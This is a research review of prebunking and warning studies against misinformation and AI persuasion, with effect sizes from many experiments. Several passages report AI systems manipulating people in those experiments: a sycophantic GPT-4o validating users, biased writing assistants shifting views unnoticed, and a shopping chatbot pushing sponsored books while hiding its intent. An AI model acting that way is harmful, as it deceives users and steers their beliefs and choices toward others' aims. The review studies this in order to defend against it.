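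The two sides disagree partly because they analyzed different data. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had eight experiments with a game and five control groups for comparison. Simchon and colleagues had far more data and included videos, which could work better than games. They also fitted one statistical model to all the experiments, while their critics calculated an effect for each experiment and then averaged them. These differences don't fully explain the conflict, because Simchon and colleagues report the benefit for games as well.

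Stafford's one reason for hesitating over the larger analysis is that both analyses used data from the same research group. If the group's false headlines are obviously false in ways that real ones aren't, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Pooling 33 experiments with the same flaw would not remove it. He also points to an independent study from 2024, which found that training made people more skeptical but no better at telling true news from false. Even so, he says the new analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

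### What other tests add

Results from other laboratories have mostly supported the critics of Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 353 Canadian undergraduates in which the game raised suspicion but had no detectable effect on discrimination. The main exception was a study of 1,002 Indian adults, whose discrimination improved by 0.45. They all rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier.

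Seabrooke's team therefore gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Participants didn't get better at telling true headlines from false ones (d = 0.04), even when they saw the sets in the original order, so an easier second set can't fully explain the earlier result. Suspicion didn't rise significantly across the whole sample either, which doesn't fit either side's account very well. The experiment was small. The team chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, and each test had only two true headlines and six false ones.

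The team suggests some reasons the game might not help. Players practice spotting misinformation but get little practice recognizing reliable news, and telling the two apart requires both skills. The techniques in the game also appear in honest reporting. For example, players learn that polarization is a warning sign, but reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarized way.

The designers of the games have acted on the criticism. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises with feedback after Bad News and tested them in an experiment with 2,558 people. According to figures from Seabrooke's team, those who only played the game became more suspicious (d = 0.35) but no better at discrimination (−0.05), as the critics had said. Those who also did the exercises became more suspicious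 too, but by less (0.16), and their discrimination improved by a tiny amount (0.06).

Training does not always make people more suspicious. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, researchers gave participants true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some arguing for delay. One of the inoculations made people slightly better at judging false statements in favor of delay (an effect of 0.11). It had a negligible effect on the other statements, including true ones in favor of delay. If people had only learned to distrust that side, they would have rejected its true statements too. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

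Some forms of prebunking probably improve discernment a little. The evidence that the game Bad News does so without added feedback is weak and depends heavily on which headlines the researchers chose.

### The pooled effects

Larger reviews report larger effects, partly because they measure outcomes that are easier to achieve. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies published between 2020 and 2024 with 85,373 participants, found that inoculated people rated misleading content as less credible (d = 0.35) and said they were less willing to share it (d = 0.23). An effect of 0.35 means the average inoculated person was more skeptical of misleading content than about 64% of people without the training. Both results are short-term. They also concern only misleading content, so Training B would have done well on either measure.

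*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covers real information as well as misinformation. Across 42 studies with 42,530 people, inoculation made misinformation less credible to participants (d = −0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20). If the second result is right, inoculation does not make people suspicious of information in general, since that would have made them believe real information less. Credibility discernment also improved (d = 0.20), which puts the average inoculated person ahead of about 58% of people without the training.

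The second number may well be wrong. In a letter to the journal, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked the data against the original studies and found that at least 11 of the studies behind the estimate for real information, carrying 41.1% of its weight, had measured something else. They would exclude another 11 or more from the estimate for misinformation, carrying 35.7% of its weight. They also found six sets of data from the wrong experimental groups and three studies with implausible guesses about sample size. The review's comparison of active and passive inoculation is also flawed because it sorted treatments by medium and counted every video as active, even when viewers only watched.

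Two weeks before the letter appeared, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) published *Correction*, which revised the description of their methods but none of the effect sizes. They acknowledged that they had allowed studies without full randomization. When a study reported only its total number of participants, they had divided that number equally between the groups. They had asked for missing statistics from four studies, received no replies, and reconstructed the effects from what was available.

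The discernment estimate of 0.20 holds up better than the others, since the letter criticizes it for omitting at least two studies, not for including the wrong ones. But the meta-analysis based it on only 12 studies and calculated discernment by subtracting one rating from another, which can make suspicion look like skill. Seabrooke's team adds that among the studies in both Lu's review and the Southampton reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news, as the critics would expect. A gain of 0.20 is therefore best treated as a generous estimate for people tested soon after the training, as they were in 35 of the 42 studies.

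### From the laboratory to YouTube

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested the same videos on paid and unpaid viewers to see how much of the effect remains without payment. They worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make five animations of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. Each video warns viewers about the technique, explains what is wrong with it and shows a harmless example, in one case from the cartoon series *Family Guy*.

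In six randomized trials with 6,464 Americans, participants watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in either a manipulative version or a similar neutral one. The table shows how much the videos improved participants' ability to tell the two versions apart on three measures: whether the post uses the technique, whether it is trustworthy, and whether the participant would share it.

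| Video | Technique (d) | Trust (d) | Sharing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

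People improved much more at recognizing the technique than at acting on that recognition. For false dichotomies, the gain in recognition was about twice the gain in judging trustworthiness and three times the gain in sharing decisions. These gains are difference scores, so added suspicion could account for part of them. However, the posts were matched, which makes it less likely that the true items were simply too easy.

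For the field experiment, the team ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as advertisements before other YouTube videos. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of them one voluntary question about which technique a sentence used. One sentence claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or has no effect at all. The team compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

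Viewers identified the technique about 5% more often. The standardized effect (Cohen's h, a measure for proportions) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The effect was larger for the false-dichotomy video (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05). For single sentences, it ranged from 0.01 for a headline about an airline's heartwarming gesture to 0.21 for a false choice between schools and crime.

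The false-dichotomy video had an effect of 0.68 in the laboratory and 0.13 on YouTube. The two measures differed slightly, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. Laboratory participants had agreed to watch the video and answered questions straight afterwards. YouTube viewers saw it as an advertisement they had not asked for, and half of them answered more than 18 hours later. The researchers could not measure how long the gain lasted beyond that first day, but a later field study on Instagram examined this question.

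Even the small gain on YouTube could be due partly to how the study was run. People could skip the advertisement, so the trained group included only those who had watched for 30 seconds, who may already have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every sentence in the test was manipulative, so the test could not measure whether viewers also began to see manipulation where there was none. Viewers who had just heard the phrase "false dichotomy" might also have picked it from the list of answers because it was familiar.

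The low price is the best argument for the campaign. Each view cost about five cents, so $50,000 would buy a million views. An effect of 0.09 can mean at most 4.5 extra correct answers per 100 people, or 45,000 in a million. Each additional person who can name the technique a day later would therefore cost at least $1.11, which is cheap if naming it helps them.

Naming a manipulation technique when asked is easier than noticing it unprompted, because a survey question such as "is this post manipulative?" tells people what to look for. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation helps people recognize techniques when asked about them directly. They tested whether it also helps people spot emotional manipulation on their own and disengage from it while scrolling, and found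 that its effectiveness was limited.

### Rating a headline and resisting a conversation

In almost all of these studies, participants read posts of a sentence or two and rate them one at a time. The researchers often wrote the posts themselves to display one technique clearly. The woman who discusses meat with her assistant for a month may never see such a clear example. If the assistant slants the conversation only by choosing which facts to mention, she could correctly rate every reply as accurate and still adopt the view the sponsor wanted.

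An AI assistant can respond to objections, unlike a headline. A study participant who recognizes a false dichotomy in a post has finished the task, but in a conversation with an assistant, pointing it out would be only one turn in a long discussion. If the assistant accepted her objection graciously, she might even trust it more afterwards.

Most prebunking studies also measure how reliable a post seems rather than how far people's views move, which Fransen and colleagues objected to. We can't use a d of 0.35 on credibility ratings to calculate how much of a 10-point persuasive effect prebunking would prevent. To find that out, researchers have to measure the attitudes of trained and untrained people after they talk to a persuader, as a few have now done with chatbots.

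Even d′ would be hard to calculate for her, because someone must first sort the items into manipulative and sound. This is simple when the researchers wrote the manipulative items themselves. There is no agreed way to sort true but one-sided arguments about eating meat.

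## How protection fades and what boosters restore

Most of these results come from people tested soon after training, but the woman talks with her assistant for a month. How well she is protected over that month depends partly on how quickly the training's effect fades and whether a booster, a short repeat or reminder of the training, can restore it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in five experiments with 11,759 Americans, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They started from three models of what makes protection last. In the motivation model, training makes people realize that someone could mislead them, and they stay protected for as long as they want to defend themselves. This is McGuire's idea of threat, extended over time. In the memory model, people stay protected for as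 long as they remember the lesson, so protection should fade as other memories do, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the third model, which combines the two, motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, and protection then depends mostly on memory.

The models imply different boosters. Reminding people that manipulators exist should be enough if motivation matters most, but people need to hear the lesson again if memory does.

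### What was left after a month

In the first experiment, 1,825 people either did a word-sorting task or read a text that described the scientific consensus that humans are warming the planet and warned about false petitions disputing it. Either immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, participants read such a petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The correct answer is 97%. Each person took this test at only one of the three times, so an earlier test could not refresh their memory.

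When people were tested immediately, the petition lowered untrained people's average estimate from 84% to 80%, while trained people's average rose from 85% to 92%. If the text had only blocked the petition's effect, the trained average would have stayed at 85%. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from a fact that people had just learned.

The second experiment tested Bad News on 674 people, who rated the reliability of misleading posts. The other three used versions of the emotional-language video from the YouTube study, and participants rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives the effects in Cohen's d, compared with untrained people. The video row comes from the last experiment, which had 2,220 participants at the end.

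| Training | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days, no booster | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same text again) |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant (5-minute version of the game) |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video again), 0.26 (threat video), 0.44 (memory video) |

The text lost about half its effect in 8 days but much less over the following three weeks. The game lost more than two thirds of its effect in 9 days. Almost half of the players dropped out before day 29, leaving an average of 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

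The video seems to have lasted best, with 78% of its effect left after 29 days. But Maertens and colleagues also report that without a booster, the video's effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks. These results probably differ because everyone in the last experiment had also rated posts right after watching the video, which the researchers count as a booster. Someone who watched the video and then scrolled on would probably keep less than 78% of the effect.

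### Which boosters worked

Comparing boosted people with untrained people overstates what a booster adds, because the difference also includes any effect of the original training. People who read the text twice did better at day 29 than people who read it once, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.19, p = 0.085). Neither the boosted nor the unboosted players of the game clearly differed from untrained people.

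For the video, the researchers compared three boosters, shown about 9 days after the original. One was the same video again. The threat video used emotional music and warned of manipulative content without explaining how it works. The memory video explained the technique again without the music or the warnings. People who had seen only the original video, and only once, scored 0.34 points higher on the discernment scale than untrained people. The difference was 0.36 points for those who saw it twice, 0.38 for those who also saw the threat video and 0.64 for those who also saw the memory video.

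Showing people the same video again therefore added almost nothing. The memory video added 0.30 points, roughly three times the standard error that the reported tests imply, so the gain is probably real. It is the best evidence in the five experiments that a booster can do more than the original training, but it comes from one video about one technique.

### Is it memory or motivation?

Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main factor and motivation a lesser one. They tested memory with factual questions about the training and measured motivation by asking people how far they agreed with statements, for example that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. In all three formats, repeating the training improved memory but did not significantly increase motivation. People who remembered more of the training also resisted better. For the game, motivation was significantly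 linked to memory but not directly to resistance. Memory was the stronger factor even though the memory questions were a less consistent measure than the motivation statements, which would normally make memory look less important than it is.

But careful participants probably both remember a video better and judge posts better, so the link between memory and resistance could partly reflect carefulness. Boosters were assigned at random, which avoids this problem, but their results don't fit the memory model neatly. Seeing the original video again raised memory scores by 0.66 points and the memory video raised them by 0.54, yet only the memory video clearly improved discernment. The short version of Bad News also improved players' memory of the original game without a detectable gain in resistance, so being able to answer questions about a lesson doesn't seem to be enough to produce resistance.

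The case against motivation is weaker still. The threat video did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the experiment can't show what higher motivation would do. John Banas, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation studies, doubted that the video would ever have worked, since people who feel threatened still need something to think through. He said this in the published reviews of *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation*, and the researchers agreed and added the point to their paper.

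In the five experiments, most of the loss of protection came early, which contradicts McGuire's prediction that protection grows for a few days before it fades. The experiments don't rule out the gain he found after two days, because their earliest delayed test came after four days.

Another reviewer objected to the phrase "long-term" in the title, saying that nobody would call a vaccine long-lasting if it had only been shown to work for 30 days. The researchers kept the title, arguing that in memory research anything beyond a few seconds is called long-term. But they added a warning that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster.

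### The video that did not seem to fade

One field study found no fading over five months. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. The advertisement's weakened dose of manipulation was an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer." Between one and ten days later, an Instagram poll asked users which manipulation technique another invented headline used, with two possible answers. About 60% of users who had watched the video answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. In a second poll five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%. The gap was about 21 percentage points in the first poll and 22 in the second.

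Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months. Users born in April, July or October formed the control group and did not see the video. This is nearly as good as random assignment, because birth month is unlikely to affect how well people spot manipulation. But the researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half the video, about 45,000 of the 375,597 people it reached, and they could not filter the control group in the same way.

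As in the YouTube study, the people who kept watching may already have been better at recognizing manipulation. If so, part of the gap existed before they saw the video, and there is no reason to expect that part to fade. This would explain a gap that stays the same for five months at least as well as the possibility that nobody forgot the lesson. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the YouTube study had a similar filter and found a much smaller difference.

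Another problem is that fewer than 1% of the users who saw either poll answered it. The first poll drew 403 answers from each group, and the second drew 244 from the video group and 432 from the control group. Van der Linden's team acknowledge that more motivated viewers may have been more likely to answer. They also think that few people probably answered both polls, so they compared two different samples instead of following the same people over time. The control group's score rose by 6 points between the polls without any training, which could be chance or could mean that a different sort of person answered in July.

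Because the samples were small, the true gap could have shrunk by about 9 points or grown by about 11, so the study can't rule out moderate fading. It is evidence against very fast fading, at least for this simple task, unless the gap came mostly from differences in who watched and who answered.

Van der Linden's team suggest that a lesson on a single technique is easier to remember. This could explain why the Instagram video outlasted Bad News, which teaches six techniques. It can't explain why the Instagram video outlasted the videos that Maertens's team tested, since those taught the same single technique.

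The type of test could matter more. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* measured recognition with one headline and two possible answers, so, as on YouTube, viewers only had to recognize a phrase from the video. In the Maertens experiments, viewers had to rate ten posts, some of them neutral, and were not given technique names to choose from. People can often recognize a phrase long after they can no longer use the idea behind it. The question may also have been odd, because the control group scored 38%, while people who guessed would have scored 50%.

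### What a schedule of boosters could achieve

The following model uses invented numbers to show how much the timing of boosters can matter. Suppose that protection halves every 14 days and that each booster restores it completely. If h is the number of days in which protection halves and T is the number of days between boosters, the average protection, as a share of the initial level, is:

average protection = h / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

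The last expression in parentheses is the share of protection that people lose between boosters. With a booster every 30 days, protection averages 14 / (30 × 0.693) × (1 − 0.226), or about 52%. With one every 10 days, it averages 14 / (10 × 0.693) × (1 − 0.610), or about 79%.

Protection is below its average just before a booster, when it is down to 23% on the 30-day schedule and 61% on the 10-day schedule. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening will sometimes do so when protection is lowest.

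In the invented example of attitudes to meat, fresh training removed 4 points of a 10-point persuasive effect. With a booster every 30 days, training would remove about 2.1 points on average, and with one every 10 days, about 3.2. Even the more frequent boosters would leave more than two thirds of the effect, because boosters can only restore the training's original protection.

In the text experiment, protection fell faster in the first week than the model predicts, and more slowly afterwards. The model also assumes that a booster restores all protection, but neither the second showing of the video nor the short version of Bad News clearly improved resistance. The model may, however, underestimate how long protection lasts after many boosters. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting could slow down after enough of them, as it does with other things people study repeatedly, but none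 of their experiments gave people more than one deliberate booster.

Boosters are also hard to deliver. Only 12% of the people the Instagram campaign reached watched half of a 19-second video even once, so an advertiser could not rely on people to watch one every ten days.

### Daily conversations as practice or as attack

The participants in these experiments mostly went back to their ordinary lives between the training and the test. The woman with the assistant would meet the persuader every evening, which could either strengthen or weaken her protection.

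The conversations could work as practice. If she notices on the third evening that the assistant has again mentioned only the facts that favor meat, she has used the lesson and will probably remember it better. Earlier experiments with Bad News, reported by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, support this. Participants took the same kind of test several times, and the repeated testing itself helped maintain the effect. However, people taking a test are told to look for manipulation. She gets no such instruction from the assistant, and on evenings when she notices nothing, she gets no practice.

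The conversations could also work as repeated attacks that wear down her resistance. *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?* (Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 2009) tested 433 people with more than one message against attitudes they already held. Inoculation became somewhat less effective after an additional attack, but it still protected people better than supportive messages, messages meant to restore the attitude afterwards, or no message at all. It made no difference whether the additional attack repeated the first one or used new content. This is encouraging for someone who faces a few attacks on a settled view, but it is weak evidence about thirty conversations with someone who has not made up her mind.

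Neither study separates the effects of practice and attack, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The trials of training against AI persuaders don't help either, because they have no delayed tests. To do so, researchers could train a large group of people and then randomly assign them to three groups for a month. One group would talk with a persuader every day, another would do the same but name any techniques they noticed after each conversation, and the third would have neutral chats. At the end, everyone would face the same new persuader on a topic none of them had discussed. If those who only talked with the persuader resisted less than those who had neutral chats, the conversations would have weakened their resistance. If they resisted more, the conversations would have worked as practice. The group that named techniques would show whether people need a prompt to benefit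 from practice.

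## Warnings and training tested against AI persuaders

Researchers tested most of the defenses described so far on headlines, essays or short videos. More recently, several teams have warned or trained people and then had an AI try to influence them. Some of these defenses removed much of the AI's influence, while others had no detectable effect.

### Warnings before an argument

The most encouraging result comes from a one-paragraph warning tested in the preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The researchers warned Americans that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. A control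 group had the same kind of conversation without the warning.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about construction and zoning and chose which of two housing organizations should get $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. One group there also learned which side the model would argue for.

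| Warning | How much less people moved (0–100 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, housing | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General warning, 15 topics | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Warning that also named the side, 15 topics | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%.

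That figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Warnings reduced the effect by an average of 2.06 points, and people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so by this calculation the reduction would be about a quarter. The results differ because averaging points and averaging percentages give different weights to the topics. Averaging percentages makes more sense if a warning removes a similar share of the effect on every topic. The researchers found no sign that the share varied, but each topic in the second experiment had only about 27 people per group, so they could easily have missed a difference.

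Another feature of the design may make the warning look weaker than it was. The model argued against each person's initial view, unless their initial rating was between 40 and 60, in which case the researchers picked the direction at random. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has talked to them, so some of the 8.42 points is probably not persuasion. Suppose unwarned people moved 8 points but would have moved 2 points without persuasion. If the warning prevented 4 points, it prevented two thirds of the persuasion, not half. Neither experiment included a group that had a neutral chat, which would have shown how much ratings shift without persuasion.

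The warning doesn't seem to have put people off AI in general. Their trust in it fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 2.4 points.

Naming the model's side added only 0.27 points to the general warning's effect, which was also not significant. But the reported test implies the true difference could be about 3 points in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain.

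*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a stronger effect with a warning that named a political side. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to correct the belief in a three-round conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

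Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources from the party they opposed. This warning reduced the correction by 23%. A stronger version, which included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 22.1% reversed their view after the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Since ChatGPT was telling the truth, the warning left these people more mistaken than they would have been without it. It also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots.

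A third group read a notice about bias in general, which said that AI labs try to fix it. This notice weakened the correction significantly less than either partisan warning did. But it also reassured people, so the difference can't be attributed solely to whether a side was named.

The conversations give some idea of how the partisan warning worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, but they weren't clearly more dismissive. This resembles what Petty and Cacioppo found when they warned students about a speech.

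### Training before the conversation

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes meant to teach people how a language model works by having them play one. Players first predict the next word in a text, as a model does in the first stage of its training. They then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose the better of two acceptable answers. Wrong choices raise their "loss," the number that a model is trained to reduce.

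Players of LLMimic produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to influence people. The game therefore partly teaches persuasion techniques, as Bad News does.

A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second asked for money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped people choose one of five hotels while giving priority to those marked "Featured." The table shows how many people did what their agent encouraged.

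| Request | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Pay with no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Choose a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

LLMimic lowered the share of people who gave in from 59.4% to 48.2%, or by about a fifth. Fan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = .045), which means a 42% drop in the odds, the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't.

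The evidence for LLMimic is thin. It had no significant effect in any one of the three scenarios, and a simple comparison of the combined percentages, without the researchers' adjustments for participants' backgrounds, gives a p-value of about .06. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money.

The experiment also cannot show what share of the persuasion LLMimic prevented, because some people would have given to Save the Children or picked a featured hotel unprompted, and no group made these decisions without an agent. LLMimic reduced donations to the charity about as much as payments to the malicious agent, so it may have made people harder to persuade regardless of the request.

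It's also unclear why LLMimic worked, if it did. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than video viewers did, but people with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade. The score may have measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Players felt more able than video viewers to explain how AI learns from data and to choose tools for programming AI, but the two groups hardly differed when asked whether they notice AI influencing their decisions (5.53 for players and 5.42 for viewers on a seven-point scale).

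Another possibility is that the tutorial made people check the hotel options more carefully, since players spent about 9.5 minutes with the hotel agent and video viewers spent about 7. A lesson can have this effect without changing anything a literacy questionnaire measures.

An AI can also act as the trainer. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MindFort, a system whose chatbot argues against something the user correctly believes and then guides the user to refute that argument. Users produce their own refutations but get help when they run out of ideas, which combines two features that McGuire's experiments kept apart.

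Each of the 61 participants completed four lessons on different topics, three about health and one about protecting nature. In one lesson they talked to the chatbot, in another they read a supportive essay, in a third they wrote refutations on their own, and in the last they had no training. Immediately after each, they read a convincing but misleading essay against the belief. On McGuire's 15-point scale, their certainty then fell by these amounts:

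| Training | Fall in certainty after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Supportive essay | 1.80 |
| Writing refutations | 1.62 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 |

The chatbot did significantly better than no training (p = .001) but not significantly better than reading or writing. When Szabó's team adjusted for how much each person had moved without training, the chatbot also did better than reading and writing. But in a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, none of the methods had a significant effect.

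The averages are also hard to reconcile. People's certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.50 after the misleading essay, which should make a net fall of about a quarter of a point. Yet the reported overall fall is 1.35 points, compared with 0.54 for the supportive essay. The researchers removed outliers, which may have affected the measures differently and could explain the discrepancy. The supportive essay did best on the overall figures, although no two methods differed significantly.

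Even if conversational training works, MindFort doesn't show that it works against AI, because the attack was a fixed essay that couldn't respond to a participant's objections.

### Where labels and warnings failed

The simplest label states that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 people and gave the result in their title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. This isn't very surprising, because people who know that an AI wrote a message still don't know its purpose or whether its argument is sound.

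Labels can also describe what the AI does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that treated whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with it. Three of the four groups saw a banner that stayed above the chat. One version said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

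The first banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The other two reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither banner significantly changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologize or make things better.

These labels may still have some effect. Ibrahim's team had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and the confidence intervals for the two explicit banners include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in how right people thought they were. The experiment also had no group that talked to a more balanced chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much influence the labels had to counter. If that influence was small, a label could counter part of it and the result would still be hard to distinguish from no effect. For example, if flattery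 made people 0.3 standard deviations surer that they were right, the reduction of 0.09 measured with the strongest banner would be almost a third of that increase.

In other experiments, the AI suggested text while people wrote, rather than arguing with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that favored one answer. The assistant changed both the views in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, writers often don't notice such changes.

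*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings reduce a biased AI's influence. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, about 2,500 people used a biased AI to help them write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, and their views moved toward its position. Similar suggestions shown as static text had less influence, so the effect didn't come only from the information they contained. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

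Naaman also said in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize AI is pushing them toward a view. Williams-Ceci pointed out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Gmail, Google Docs and social media already offer autocomplete suggestions.

Warnings also did little to protect shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored," so anyone choosing blindly would pick one of these about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, while others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

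The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the promoted books afterwards. People who reported no bias got an accuracy score of zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
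| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral one. The warning and labels reduced this effect by 5.7 points, or about 17%, which was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors imply that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to a little over a third of the effect. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because the team tested the labels on a new group of people about two weeks after testing the original chatbot.

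Salvi and colleagues then tested whether people would change their choices after learning the truth. Participants first chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, but by only 1.2 points in the search-engine group. Most people who had chosen their book before the explanation chose it again afterwards.

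People who had already seen the warning and the labels changed their minds as much as those who had not. So they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. It could have worked like the demonstration in Sagarin's advertising experiment, by showing people that someone had fooled them. But nobody tested whether the shoppers were better at resisting the next chatbot.

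### Why some warnings worked

Only three of these experiments allow even a rough comparison of how much influence a warning removed. Warnings reduced the AI's influence by 48% in the political conversations, 28% in the economic ones and about 17% in the shopping task. The first two figures are for influence on beliefs, and the third is for influence on choices. A true reduction of about 37% would be at the edge of all three confidence intervals. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to when labeled "significant" or "not significant", although the warnings probably did differ in strength.

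The results may differ because a warning has to reveal the AI's motive and not just its presence, though knowing the motive is not enough. The labels that only identified an AI had no effect, while Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned manipulation and worked. But the writers knew that their assistant was biased and the shoppers knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, and neither group gained clear protection.

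Warning people of a hostile motive may not always be necessary either. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave people medical tasks with AI recommendations and told them how often the AI was wrong. People followed its incorrect suggestions less, and picked up less of its bias, when this information emphasized the risk of error rather than the AI's accuracy.

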